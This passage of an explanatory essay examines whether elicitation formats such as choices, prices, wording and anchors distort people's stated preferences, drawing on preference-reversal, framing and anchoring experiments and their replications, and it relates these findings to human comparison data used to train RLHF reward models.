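# Does formal elicitation of beliefs and values distort what people actually think?

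## What does it mean for a question to distort an answer?

Elicitation is any procedure that gets people to state a belief, preference or value in a recordable form. Examples include opinion surveys, betting tasks, rating scales and the side-by-side comparisons that AI companies collect to train chatbots. Since the late 1960s psychologists, and later economists, have run experiments to test whether the procedure helps create the answer it records. If so, two ways of asking for the same thing can produce different answers, and anyone who acts on them needs to know which, if either, is what people think.

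In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic describes a highway safety problem that he published with Tversky and Sattath in 1988. Program X costs $55 million and saves more lives than program Y, but it costs more per life saved. When asked to choose, 67% of people chose X. Other groups saw the same problem with one of its four numbers missing, and had to fill in the number that would make the two programs equally attractive. Someone who writes $40 million as the cost of X implies that X is too expensive at $55 million and that she would therefore choose Y. By this inference, only 4% favoured X.

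Both tasks are meant to measure how people weigh the extra lives against the extra money. An agency that surveyed the public before choosing would have built X after one questionnaire and Y after the other.

### What has to stay the same

A belief is something a person takes to be true. A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, usually a probability from 0 to 1. A preference ranks one option above another. A value is what a person counts as good or worth having, either in general, such as honesty or safety, or as an amount, such as what she would pay for cleaner air.

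One requirement of rational choice theories is description invariance, which means that equivalent descriptions of the same options must produce the same order of preference. A person with $5,600 in the bank who misplaces a $100 bill can think of this as losing $100, or as having $5,500 instead of $5,600. Both descriptions fit the same facts, but Slovic suggests that the second is less painful. Psychologists call it a framing effect when redescribing the options changes people's answers. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) present such effects as clear violations of description invariance.

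Procedure invariance requires that equivalent methods of asking give the same order of preference. Weighing meets this requirement, since the heavier of two stones comes out heavier whether you compare them on a pan balance or weigh each separately on a sliding scale. In the highway problem, the order of preference changed with the response mode, the form an answer must take. One version required a choice and the other a number.

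Such a failure shows that the two sets of answers cannot both reflect one stable ranking, but it does not show which set is wrong. Slovic notes that when people price a gamble higher than their own choices would justify, calling this "overpricing" does not imply that the choices reveal their true preference and the price is the error.

Two more terms make it possible to say what is at stake. A captured view is an answer that reflects something the person held before anyone asked, and that she would express under other reasonable formats too. A manufactured view owes its content to the format and would not appear under an equally reasonable one. (The two do not cover every case. Someone might make up her mind only when asked, and still have reached the same conclusion however the question came.)

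### Three umpires

Slovic opens his paper with a story that Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler told in 1990 about three baseball umpires discussing how they call pitches. The first says he calls them as he sees them, the second says he calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them."

Tversky and Thaler used the three umpires to describe three views of what values might be. In the first view, values exist, like body temperature, and people report them as well as they can, perhaps with some bias. In the second, people know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. In the third, people commonly form their values when someone asks for them. Tversky and Thaler thought the evidence fitted the third view best. In a research report, Tversky wrote that perhaps the main reason for taking this view is that people's choices depend on how they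 are asked.

What counts as distortion depends on how people hold their values. If values exist to be measured, like temperature, a distorting question is an inaccurate measure, and the remedy is a more accurate one. If people know their values outright, an answer can be wrong only because the person lied, misspoke or misheard the question. If people form their values in the course of answering, there is no earlier value for the question to distort, but we can still criticize how the answer was produced. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic drew this conclusion in 1993 about surveys that ask what people would pay to protect a wetland. They argued that the designers of such surveys should work as architects, who have to defend what they build, rather than as archaeologists uncovering what is already there.

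The same view of preferences need not hold for every question. Slovic applies the constructive view, that people form preferences when asked, to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as surgical treatments, careers and environmental policies. By contrast, a man who has taken his coffee black for twenty years does not construct a preference when he orders it. In *Knowing What You Want* (1988), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein similarly argue that careful questioning may be neutral where people have well-defined opinions, but can strongly shape the answer where they do not know what they want.

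### Five things that can lie behind a changed answer

Random error does not count as distortion here. An annotator (a person whom a company pays or recruits to judge AI outputs) might prefer the left-hand answer but click the right-hand button. Such slips happen in both directions, so they add noise to the total without reversing which answer comes out ahead.

Deliberate misreporting counts as distortion. A person who is asked for the lowest price at which she would sell a lottery ticket may name a higher one out of a habit of haggling. Her answer then misstates her view without changing it. In 1979, the economists Grether and Plott tested for this in their experiments.

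Misunderstanding a question also counts as distortion. An annotator who is asked to pick the "more helpful" of two answers might assume this means the more detailed one. He then honestly reports which answer he thinks is more detailed, although he was asked which is more helpful.

Views that people form on the spot are harder to classify. Suppose a patient hears about two treatments in the morning and must decide by the afternoon. She has no existing preference, so she forms one from whatever the consultation brings to mind, which psychologists call a constructed preference. If she would have made the same decision had the surgeon talked about survival rates instead of death rates, the format has distorted nothing, even though her preference is only hours old. If her decision would have flipped, the wording supplied the content of her preference and the view is manufactured.

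Finally, a question can distort the record of what people think even when the person answering has no view at all. Suppose a survey asks a man whether he supports a trade bill he has never heard of, with no option for "don't know", and he ticks "somewhat agree". His answer is a non-attitude. It doesn't distort his opinion, because he had none, but the published table will wrongly count him as a supporter. Fischhoff and his colleagues describe a related danger, that a procedure can suggest more clarity and coherence than people's opinions have, and so draw out judgments that are too extreme.

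A single tick on a form looks the same whichever of the five produced it, but patterns across many people can sometimes rule one out. In the highway problem, slips that fall equally both ways would pull each result towards 50%, but they could not move the majority from one program to the other. Misunderstanding is harder to rule out, since filling in a missing number takes more thought than choosing. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic favoured construction. Choosing encourages people to use a simple rule that is easy to justify, such as taking the program that does better on what matters most, here lives, while filling in the number forces them to put an explicit price on the difference in lives.

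### How comparisons train a model

AI developers now rely on elicited judgments of this sort. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people will probably prefer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. First, developers teach a language model to answer questions instead of just continuing text. Second, they collect human preferences between possible answers and use these to fit a reward model, a second model that scores any answer. Third, the language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

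In the second step, elicitation, developers ask people to compare two answers, largely because people find this much easier than writing an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give a real example in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, noted that political positions can change and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer. The label used in training records only that preference, not whether the person liked the correct name, the caution or the fuller reply.

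To turn such labels into scores, developers usually use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each answer a score r and sets

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If answer A has a score of 2.0 and answer B has a score of 0.9, the gap is 1.1. The formula gives 1/(1 + exp(−1.1)), or about 0.75, so it predicts that A wins about three in four comparisons.

Training reverses this process. Developers start with the annotators' choices and adjust the reward model's scores to make those choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. If 75 annotators in 100 pick A, a model that scores both answers equally has an average penalty of 0.69 per comparison. Scoring A 1.1 higher than the other answer lowers the average to 0.56, the minimum possible. Only the gap affects the penalty,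 so scores of 102 and 100.9 would fit exactly as well as any other pair 1.1 apart. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, accordingly describes a reward model as a proxy that developers train from comparisons, "not an absolute measurement device".

The formula also assumes that there is a score to find. Lambert says explicitly that each item has a latent strength, and that the preferences people express are a noisy reflection of it. This is the first umpire's position written as an equation. In it, r is a property of the answer, and no term represents how someone asked.

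The highway figures illustrate what that omission can do, although nobody has trained a reward model on them. If 67% prefer X, the formula scores X 0.71 above Y. If 4% do, it scores X 3.18 below Y. The programs are the same in both cases, but their ranking reverses. A developer who collected only one of the two kinds of answer would get a model that fit the data well and wouldn't see the problem, because a format effect that runs evenly through all the data can't be distinguished from a preference.

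Engineers have a reasonable reply. Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry form a useful approximation that often works well, and a team that wants a chatbot people enjoy using may not care whether r names anything real. The assumption bears more weight when someone reads the scores as a record of human values. (Reinforcement learning has its own technical sense of "value", a numerical estimate of future reward, and Lambert complains that papers on RLHF do not always keep the two apart.)

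### How much training still rests on human comparisons

The share in late 2026 is smaller than it was in 2022, when RLHF was central to the standard training method, but nobody outside the companies can say how large it is. Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that RLHF is "now just one piece" of the training that follows a model's initial training on web text.

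For mathematics and code, developers increasingly use rewards that a program can check, such as whether the final answer is right. For other tasks, a model often compares answers in place of people. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while an AI judgment costs less than a cent. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, people write a list of principles, and a model decides which of two answers better fits a principle from the list. With rubrics, each prompt has its own list of criteria for a judging model to apply.

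Lambert reports that leading companies still treat human comparisons as a competitive advantage, and the chip maker NVIDIA has released a large open collection, which *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) uses to train Bradley-Terry reward models. But much of the paid human work has changed. 凤凰网's Chinese report *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) follows a writer under the pseudonym Katya. On her first project, several hundred people made up questions that users might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made it ideal. The report explains that a computer can test whether code runs, but no objective test exists for a good financial analysis or a good advertisement, so AI companies pay professionals to write one. The title of PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) gives the going rate for attorneys.

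Having people write criteria is a form of elicitation, just as having them tick boxes is. A criterion is a general rule, while a comparison is a verdict on one pair, and the highway problem is a reason not to assume that the two will agree. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has low noise and high bias, though he also lists biases in human comparisons, including a preference for long answers. Adding annotators will average out the noise but won't remove a bias that the format introduces into every annotator's answer.

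## Does the form of the answer change which option people prefer?

It can, and psychologists have studied the effect most closely with gambling. In 1968 Slovic and Lichtenstein noticed that people who rated bets or chose between them relied mainly on the chances of winning and losing, while people who named buying or selling prices for the same bets relied mainly on the amounts of money involved. They reasoned that they should therefore be able to design pairs of bets in which a person would choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. Psychologists call this a preference reversal.

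### The bets in Las Vegas

In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972) describe a game they ran for ten weeks on a casino balcony, after earlier experiments with students. A professional dealer ran the game with a roulette wheel and a computer screen. Forty-four people finished at least one game, including a sheep rancher, an Air Force pilot and seven dealers who worked in the city. They played for their own money, though usually at only 5 or 10 cents a chip.

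One pair of bets looked like this:

- **P bet:** an 11/12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1/12 chance to lose 24
- **$ bet:** a 2/12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10/12 chance to lose 5

The P bet offers a high probability of winning and the $ bet a large prize. On average they pay the same:

P bet: (11/12 × 12) − (1/12 × 24) = 11 − 2 = 9 chips

$ bet: (2/12 × 79) − (10/12 × 5) = 13.17 − 4.17 = 9 chips

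A cautious player might reasonably prefer the P bet, and a player who likes long shots might prefer the $ bet. We would expect each to ask a higher price for the bet she prefers.

Players chose one bet from each pair and played it. Later the dealer showed them every bet one at a time, told them that they owned it, and asked for the smallest number of chips they would sell it for. A spin of the wheel then produced an offer. If the offer was at least the player's price, he sold the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise he played the bet. This rule, which Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published in 1964, removes the reason to haggle. Someone who thinks a bet is worth 9 chips but asks for 15 will miss an offer of 12. If he asks for only 5, he may have to sell for 7.

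Slovic reports that players chose the two bets about equally often, yet 87% of those who chose the P bet put a higher price on the $ bet. Across all ten pairs of favourable bets, players chose the P bet 229 times and then put a higher price on the $ bet 185 times (81%). They chose the $ bet 255 times and then put a higher price on the P bet only 25 times.

Lichtenstein and Slovic also swapped the wins and losses in every bet so that it lost money on average, then asked players how much they would pay to get rid of it. This tested two mundane explanations for the reversal, that people ask high prices out of habit or because they enjoy playing the bets and want to keep them. With losing bets, both motives would work against the predicted reversal, but it still appeared. In 85 of the 112 cases where players chose the $ bet over the P bet, they later offered more to get rid of the $ bet than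 to get rid of the P bet.

### What a reversal implies

Suppose a player chooses the P bet over the $ bet, then asks 10 chips for the P bet and 20 for the $ bet.

1. Her choice means that she prefers the P bet to the $ bet.
2. If her prices express the same preferences as her choices, the $ bet is exactly as good to her as 20 chips, and the P bet exactly as good as 10.
3. She prefers 20 chips to 10.
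4. So the P bet is better than the $ bet, which is as good as 20 chips, which are better than 10 chips, which are as good as the P bet. The P bet is better than itself.

There are two possible explanations, and both can be true of the same person. Her preferences may be intransitive, meaning they run in a circle. (With transitive preferences, anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.) Or the second step may be false, because the price she names is not the sum she would treat as equal to the bet when choosing. In that case, procedure invariance fails.

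Someone who stood by all these answers could lose money without playing either bet. A trader could sell her the $ bet for 20 chips, let her exchange it for the P bet, which she prefers, and then buy the P bet back for 10. She would have no bet and 10 fewer chips, and given her answers, she would have no reason to refuse the same trades again.

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, separated the two explanations with a third option, a sum of cash that they had set beforehand. People chose between the two bets, and also between the cash and each bet. The researchers then looked at reversals in which the cash lay between the person's two prices. In the example, 15 chips would do:

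| 15 chips or the $ bet? | 15 chips or the P bet? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| $ bet | 15 chips | Preferences run in a circle |
| 15 chips | 15 chips | Price of the $ bet too high |
| $ bet | P bet | Price of the P bet too low |
| 15 chips | P bet | Both prices out of line |

In the first row, she prefers the P bet to the $ bet, the $ bet to 15 chips, and 15 chips to the P bet. Her prices fit these choices, but the choices are circular. In the second row, she takes 15 chips over a bet she priced at 20. Her prices are "too high" or "too low" only relative to her own choices.

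Reversals occurred at the usual rate, between 40% and 50%. Only 10% of them came from circular preferences. The other 90% were failures of procedure invariance, and overpricing of the $ bet accounted for nearly two-thirds of all reversals. This counted against regret theory, which treats reversals as accurate reports of circular preferences that arise because people dread missing out on a large prize. The 1990 result suggests that most people who reversed gave prices that their own choices contradicted.

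### Why prices favour the long shot

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought people price an attractive bet by starting from the amount they could win and working downwards to allow for the odds and the possible loss. If they stop too early, the price stays too close to that starting amount, which is 79 chips for one bet and only 12 for the other.

The later and more general idea, scale compatibility, is that a feature of an option carries more weight when it is in the same units as the answer. When people price a bet, the prize is already a sum of money, but they have to convert the probability into money before it can affect the price. Converting takes effort and can lead to errors. A question about money may also make people think about money.

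Slovic, Griffin and Tversky tested this in 1990 by changing the prizes. Some bets paid cash, and others paid prizes that aren't measured in dollars, such as a week's pass to every cinema in town or a dinner for two. Reversals fell from 41% with the cash bets to 24% with the others. The drop is large, but matching units can't be the only cause, since about a quarter of the answers still reversed without them.

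The same idea predicts reversals in choices that don't involve gambling. Tversky and his colleagues offered people $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. When choosing between them, 74% took the earlier payment, but when naming the smallest immediate sum they would accept instead of each payment, 75% named a higher sum for the later one.

### Why choices favour the more important feature

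Choices, like prices, have a bias of their own. In 1975 Slovic had people adjust pairs of options until both were equally good. The options included typists who differed in speed and accuracy, and baseball players who differed in batting average and home runs. In a later session people chose between the options they had made equal. Their choices should have split about evenly, but they tended to take whichever option was better on the more important feature, such as the typist's accuracy.

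Tversky, Sattath and Slovic named this the prominence effect: the most important feature counts for more when people choose between options than when they fill in a number to make the options equally attractive. In the highway problem, one of their tests, program X would cut yearly road deaths from 600 to 500 for $55 million, and program Y would cut them to 570 for $12 million. X would save 70 more people for an extra $43 million, or about $614,000 per life. Choosing X implies that a life is worth at least that much, and 67% chose it. In the matching version, people filled in the cost at which X would be as attractive as Y. An answer of $40 million, for example, would imply a value of $400,000 per life. Only 4% of the matching answers implied a value high enough to favour X at $55 million.

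Irwin and her colleagues found the same reversal in 1993 when they asked people about cleaner air and a better computer. As they had predicted, people tended to choose the air but put a higher cash value on the computer, and 41% did both. Slovic suggests that there are nobler reasons for choosing clean air, while a computer makes people think of shop prices.

If people treat the chance of winning as a bet's most important feature, prominence and compatibility push in opposite directions. Choosing adds weight to the probability and pricing adds weight to the prize. (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic were less sure that prominence applies to gambles than to problems like road safety.)

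### Where people look

Eye tracking might show whether choosing between bets and pricing them change what people attend to. In *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk*, Kim, Seligman and Kable (2012) tracked the gaze of 24 people who each made 100 choices and priced 100 bets. When choosing, people looked at a bet's probability 4.3 times on average and at its prize 3.9 times. When pricing, they looked at the probability 6.1 times and at the prize 6.7 times. For 37% of the pairs with equal average payoffs, they chose the P bet twice but priced the $ bet higher. The opposite happened for under 1%.

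Kim and her colleagues also estimated how much weight the prize carried in each task. They treated the value of a bet as p × a^α, where p is the probability of winning, a is the prize and α is the weight on the prize. At α = 1 the value is just the average payoff. The estimates were 0.77 for choosing and 1.03 for pricing, and that difference is enough to produce a reversal. Take an 84% chance of $20 and a 24% chance of $70, which both pay $16.80 on average:

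| | 84% chance of $20 | 24% chance of $70 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing, α = 0.77 | 8.4 | 6.3 |
| Pricing, α = 1.03 | 18.4 | 19.1 |

Choosing and pricing also differ in that choosing involves two bets and pricing only one. Alós-Ferrer, Jaudas and Ritschel (2021), in *Attentional shifts and preference reversals*, therefore compared two ways of evaluating bets before the choice. Thirty people named a selling price for each bet. Another 29 saw the bets in groups of six and ranked them, with no mention of a price. On average, the ratio of looks at prizes to looks at probabilities was 1.42 for the people who priced and 0.73 for those who ranked.

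Among the people who priced the bets, the classic reversal occurred in 46.8% of the cases where it was possible, and the opposite reversal in 5%. Among the people who ranked them, the classic reversal fell to 8.6%, but the opposite reversal, ranking the P bet above the $ bet and then choosing the $ bet, rose to 46.4%. Taking money out of the question changed the direction of the inconsistency without removing it, so a ranking of six options cannot simply stand in for a choice between two. This also matters when annotators rate or rank AI outputs.

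Neither experiment proves that looking at a number longer makes people give it more weight, because people may look longer at whatever they have already decided to count. Kim and her colleagues suggest forcing people to look equally at both numbers to see whether the reversals shrink. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found that people overpriced a $ bet more when they looked at it more, but the link was modest, and they found no such link for P bets.

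### The economists' challenge

Economists build theories of markets on the assumption that people have consistent preferences, so they had good reason to look for a flaw. Grether and Plott wrote in 1979 that they designed their experiments "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed thirteen objections, including the suspicion that people behave oddly when they know psychologists are running the study. They used real incentives, controlled for the order of the tasks and for money already won, let people say they had no preference, and tested whether prices reflected bargaining, but the reversals remained.

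Reversals persisted when other researchers tried harder to eliminate them. Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel raised the stakes in 1982. Reilly put the money on the desk in front of each person, which lowered the rate of reversals somewhat. Knez and Smith let people trade the bets in 1986, and Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien took money from people whose answers were inconsistent.

Preference reversals did finally disappear in experiments by Chu and Chu in 1990 and by Cox and Grether a few years later. Both used markets with repetition, feedback and, in Slovic's words, "harsh penalties for being inconsistent". The result doesn't tell us what the traders preferred when they came in. They may have made mistakes with unfamiliar bets and corrected them once the mistakes cost money, as an economist might argue, but penalties for inconsistency would also teach someone with no settled ranking to make one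 up and keep to it. Reversals probably don't affect a professional who trades the same goods every day, but someone who answers a survey once and gets no feedback has none of the training that made them disappear.

### How much is random variation?

People don't always give the same answer to the same question. In the eye-tracking study by Kim and colleagues, people who saw the same pair twice made the same choice only about 79% of the time. Random variation of this kind can be a problem because it may produce more reversals in one direction than in the other.

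Loomes and Pogrebna (2015), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, give an example of 100 people who, on average, like a P bet and a $ bet equally well and have no circular preferences. An experimenter offers them a sure sum somewhat above what either bet is worth to them. They are less certain about the $ bet, so they take it over the cash 27% of the time, but they take the P bet over the cash only 7% of the time. The chance that someone picks the $ bet over the cash, the cash over the P bet and the P bet over the $ bet is 0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5, or about 13%. The chance of the opposite circle is 0.07 × 0.73 × 0.5, or about 3%. An experimenter who asked each question once would see the first circle more often than the second, and might wrongly conclude that people have circular preferences.

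The same paper criticizes the 1990 diagnosis. Tversky and his colleagues paid people according to which bet they had priced higher, so nobody had a reason to get the exact amounts right, yet the diagnosis of overpricing depends on those amounts. A single preset sum of cash can also miss the narrow range of amounts in which someone's preferences are circular.

Loomes and Pogrebna had 184 people choose eight times between a 25% chance of £50 (the $ bet) and an 80% chance of £12 (the P bet). The same people also chose between each bet and various sure sums, four times per sum, which gave an estimate of the sum they would take as often as the bet. With both measures based on choices, only 13 people favoured one bet when choosing directly but had a higher estimated sum for the other. Twelve of them showed the classic reversal, choosing the P bet but valuing the $ bet more highly.

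The same people also valued each bet directly, four times, by moving a slider to the amount of money they considered as good as the bet. Nothing on the screen referred to buying, selling or prices. Using the middle of several answers should have removed most of the reversals if random variation caused them, but 117 people still reversed in the classic direction and one in the other. The average value of the $ bet was £6.55 when inferred from choices and £18.32 when set with the slider. Eighty-five people valued the $ bet at more than £12, the most the P bet could pay, yet chose the P bet all eight times.

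They also found that people who favoured the $ bet more strongly on the slider tended to do the same with a second pair of bets (a correlation of 0.89). But how strongly people favoured it on the slider was unrelated to how strongly they favoured it in their choices (0.005). So when checking an answer, even high consistency within one format doesn't guarantee that the answer will carry over to another.

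Random variation explains more of the preference reversals once the units match. In *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, Collins and James (2015) had 60 people value bets in two ways. In one task, they named a sum of money equal in value to a bet, as in Las Vegas. In the other, they received a sum of money and stated what probability of winning a larger prize they would accept in exchange. Collins and James then fitted Blavatskyy's model, in which people have stable preferences but express them with random error.

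| Answer given in | Classic reversals, observed | Classic reversals, predicted | Opposite reversals, observed | Opposite reversals, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 45% | 21% | 3% | 20% |
| Probability | 17% | 23% | 10% | 10% |

The model predicts reversals fairly well when people answer in probabilities. When they answer in money, it predicts about as many reversals in each direction, but nearly all of the real ones went the same way. Random error can therefore explain many of the reversals that remain when people answer in probabilities instead of money, but it can't explain why people who answer in money favour the long shot.

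Collins and James warn against concluding that probabilities are the better way to ask. The lower rate of reversals shows only that answers in probabilities agreed better with choices. Their participants broke other rules of consistency more often when they answered in probabilities, for instance by valuing a bet above one with the same prize and better odds.

### When prices are steadier than choices

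*Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less* gives a reason to be cautious about trusting the choices over the prices in the gambling experiments. It reports 22 studies of context effects, in which people's preferences change with features of the situation that should not matter, such as an extra option that hardly anyone wants.

In one study, people considered a five-star restaurant 25 minutes away and a four-star restaurant 15 minutes away. When they had to choose, 33% picked the four-star one. Other people also saw a decoy, a one-star restaurant 15 minutes away, which made the four-star restaurant look good. Of those who preferred one of the first two, 63% picked the four-star one. When people instead stated the most they would pay for dinner at each place, the share who would pay more at the four-star restaurant than at the five-star one was 2% without the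 decoy and 6% with it.

Very few people would pay more for the nearer restaurant to begin with, which might have hidden an effect. But a study of rented apartments, where far more people would pay extra for one option, gave a similar result. Adding a decoy raised the share who were more likely to choose the larger apartment from 52% to 73%, while the share willing to pay more rent for it went from 81% to 77%.

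The paper's explanation is that a question about money reminds people of what similar things cost. They then compare the apartment with the rental market as well as with the other apartments on the page, so a decoy on the page matters less. This should only work if the options differ in something that affects market prices, such as floor space. The effect does not require a numerical answer. In another study, people only said which of two lottery tickets they would pay more for, or charge more for, and these answers were also steadier than choices.

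But steadier answers may not be closer to what people want. Even without a decoy, a third of people chose the nearer restaurant, yet almost nobody would pay more for it. Someone who wants a quick dinner close to home may still state a higher price for a five-star restaurant because she knows that such restaurants charge more. The decoy would then have little effect on her stated price because that price reflects what restaurants charge, and it would be weak evidence of where she would rather eat tonight.

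## Do wording, order and suggested numbers change what people say they value?

In the gambling experiments, people ranked the same bets differently when they chose between them and when they priced them. Even when people are asked for the same kind of answer, redescribing the options, mentioning a number first or swapping the order of two questions sometimes changes what they say, though none of these should affect what they value. Surveys about the environment have the reverse problem, in that answers may hardly change even when the quantity on offer changes a hundredfold.

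### Lives saved and lives lost

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between program A, which would save 200 people, and program B, which had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose A. A second group read about the same programs in terms of deaths. Under A, 400 people would die, and under B, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In this group, 78% chose B.

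Tversky and Kahneman's explanation comes from their prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and each further life adds a little less than the one before. Suppose n lives feel worth n^0.88, using the exponent they later estimated from gambles for money. The word "saved" makes people start from 600 deaths and count gains. Saving 200 for certain is then worth 106, while a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth 279/3, or 93, so people prefer the certain option. If the options instead describe how many will "die", people start from no deaths and count losses, so 400 certain deaths weigh 195, a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths weighs 186, and the gamble seems less bad.

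The effect replicates, but it is smaller than it first appeared. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated the problem with 36 groups of participants, more than 6,000 people in all. They found an effect of about 0.6, compared with 1.1 in the original, on a standard scale where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. If people were otherwise evenly split, an effect of 0.6 would mean that roughly 63% chose the gamble under one wording and 37% under the other.

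A more basic objection is that the two wordings may not be equivalent. People may read "200 people will be saved" as at least 200, since more might survive by other means. They may also read "400 will die" as at least 400, which means Program A saves 200 or fewer. The gamble saves 200 on average under either wording, so someone who reads the numbers this way and prefers Program A under the first wording but the gamble under the second is responding sensibly to different information. Mandel (2014) tested this in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* Most people did read the numbers as "at least", and the framing effect vanished when he stated that they were exact.

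But Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson still found the effect in 2013 when they added the word "exactly", as did Chick, Reyna and Corbin in 2016 after telling people how to read the numbers. The ambiguity may well contribute to the original result, but it's unlikely to be the whole cause.

Reyna and Brainerd found in the 1990s that the framing effect fades if the gamble leaves out the phrase about nobody being saved. Prospect theory has difficulty explaining this because it assigns zero value to saving zero lives, so the phrase should make no difference. Reyna and Brainerd think that people reduce the options to a gist, "some people are saved" against "maybe nobody is", and that the wording decides which gist they get.

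### A price from a social security number

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move toward a number they have just considered. In a 1974 study, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number it landed on, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen a 10 and 45% among people who had seen a 65.

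In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec applied the method to six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard, which they showed to 55 business students. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a dollar price, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay for it. The answers could lead to real purchases under the same kind of rule as in the Las Vegas game, so the students had reason to be accurate.

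Students whose digits were in the lowest fifth would pay an average of $16 for the keyboard, and those in the highest fifth would pay $56. For every product, students with higher digits offered more. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball and the highly rated wine above the ordinary one. They seemed to know which of two similar products they valued more, but not how much either was worth to them.

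Ariely and his colleagues called this combination coherent arbitrariness. They suppose that a person has only a range of acceptable prices for ordinary wine, say $5 to $30. If her digits are 25, the range doesn't settle whether she should buy at $25, but she has to answer, so she says yes. She then prices the better wine above $25 and keeps her later prices consistent with that first answer. Someone who saw only those prices would think she was a sensible customer with steady tastes.

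People already know roughly what wine costs, so the researchers also tested something with no market price. They played 132 people, mostly students, a 30-second high-pitched scream through headphones. They first asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then stated, nine times, the least they would accept to hear the sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. The average was 40 cents among those first asked about 10 cents and 60 cents among those first asked about 50. Everyone had just heard the sound, so unfamiliarity with it can't explain the gap.

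### Did the result replicate?

In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the product experiment with students in Los Angeles, using random numbers from a computer. When 79 students named selling prices, the random number and the price had a statistically significant link for only one of the six products, a financial calculator. In another version, 78 students named buying prices, and there was no link for any of the products. They also found no link when people priced lotteries.

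In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) reran the noise experiment with 116 students in Bologna. The average price was 19.6 cents after the low anchor and 25.2 cents after the high one, a difference of 29%, compared with 50% in the original. A gap at least that large would turn up about one time in four if the anchor had no effect (p = 0.253). The gap also depends on a rule taken from the original study, which lowered any price above 100 cents to 101. Without that rule, the averages were almost identical.

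They used the result to make a general argument about surprising findings. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of every 100 surprising hypotheses are true, and that experiments detect 80% of true effects and wrongly report an effect for 5% of false hypotheses. Researchers will get 8 true positives and 4.5 false ones, so about a third of their discoveries will be wrong. If the experiments are small and detect only 20% of true effects, more than two-thirds will be wrong. With the 80% detection rate, one independent replication of each discovery would leave 6.4 true positives and about 0.2 false ones.

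Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson replied on their blog, Data Colada, in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2013). They argued that people were misreading the Bologna experiment as a failure to replicate. Its results were compatible with no effect, but also with a standardized effect of 0.64, which is fairly large. Nearly half of the prices in Bologna were 10 cents or less, and rounding can hide differences between prices that low. If an anchor doubles the payment someone wants from 3 cents to 6, and she rounds to the nearest 5, she writes 5 either way. Longer noises also raised prices by less in Bologna than in the original experiment, and relative to the effect of duration, the anchor's effect was about as large in both.

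The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Maniadis and his colleagues didn't consider their own evidence conclusive, and they acknowledged that the plausible ranges for the two studies must overlap. They couldn't make a full comparison because the original data from the noise experiment are lost. Uri and colleagues did not claim that the effect occurs everywhere. A single experiment of this size could not have settled the question.

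They also showed that the original's p-values did not look like the product of selective reporting, though such a test cannot detect altered data. Two other papers by Ariely have since been retracted. *Psychological Science* retracted the second, a 2002 paper on deadlines, in September 2026 after the same three bloggers published evidence of tampering in its data, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* (2026). Ariely has said that the data cannot be trusted and that he isn't sure how it happened. Neither retraction concerns the anchoring experiments, but the case for anchoring is safer if it rests on other people's data.

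Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, investigated why the earlier teams disagreed. Their first experiment had 116 students, some in a marketing class and some in a laboratory. The anchor was either social security digits or a card from a numbered deck. It shifted the students' valuations, and neither the setting nor the source of the number detectably changed the effect. In a second experiment, it also did not matter whether students thought they were taking part in research or in a class exercise.

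| Experiment on buying or selling products | Source of the number | People | Correlation between number and price, by product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariely and colleagues | Social security digits | 55 | 0.32 to 0.52 |
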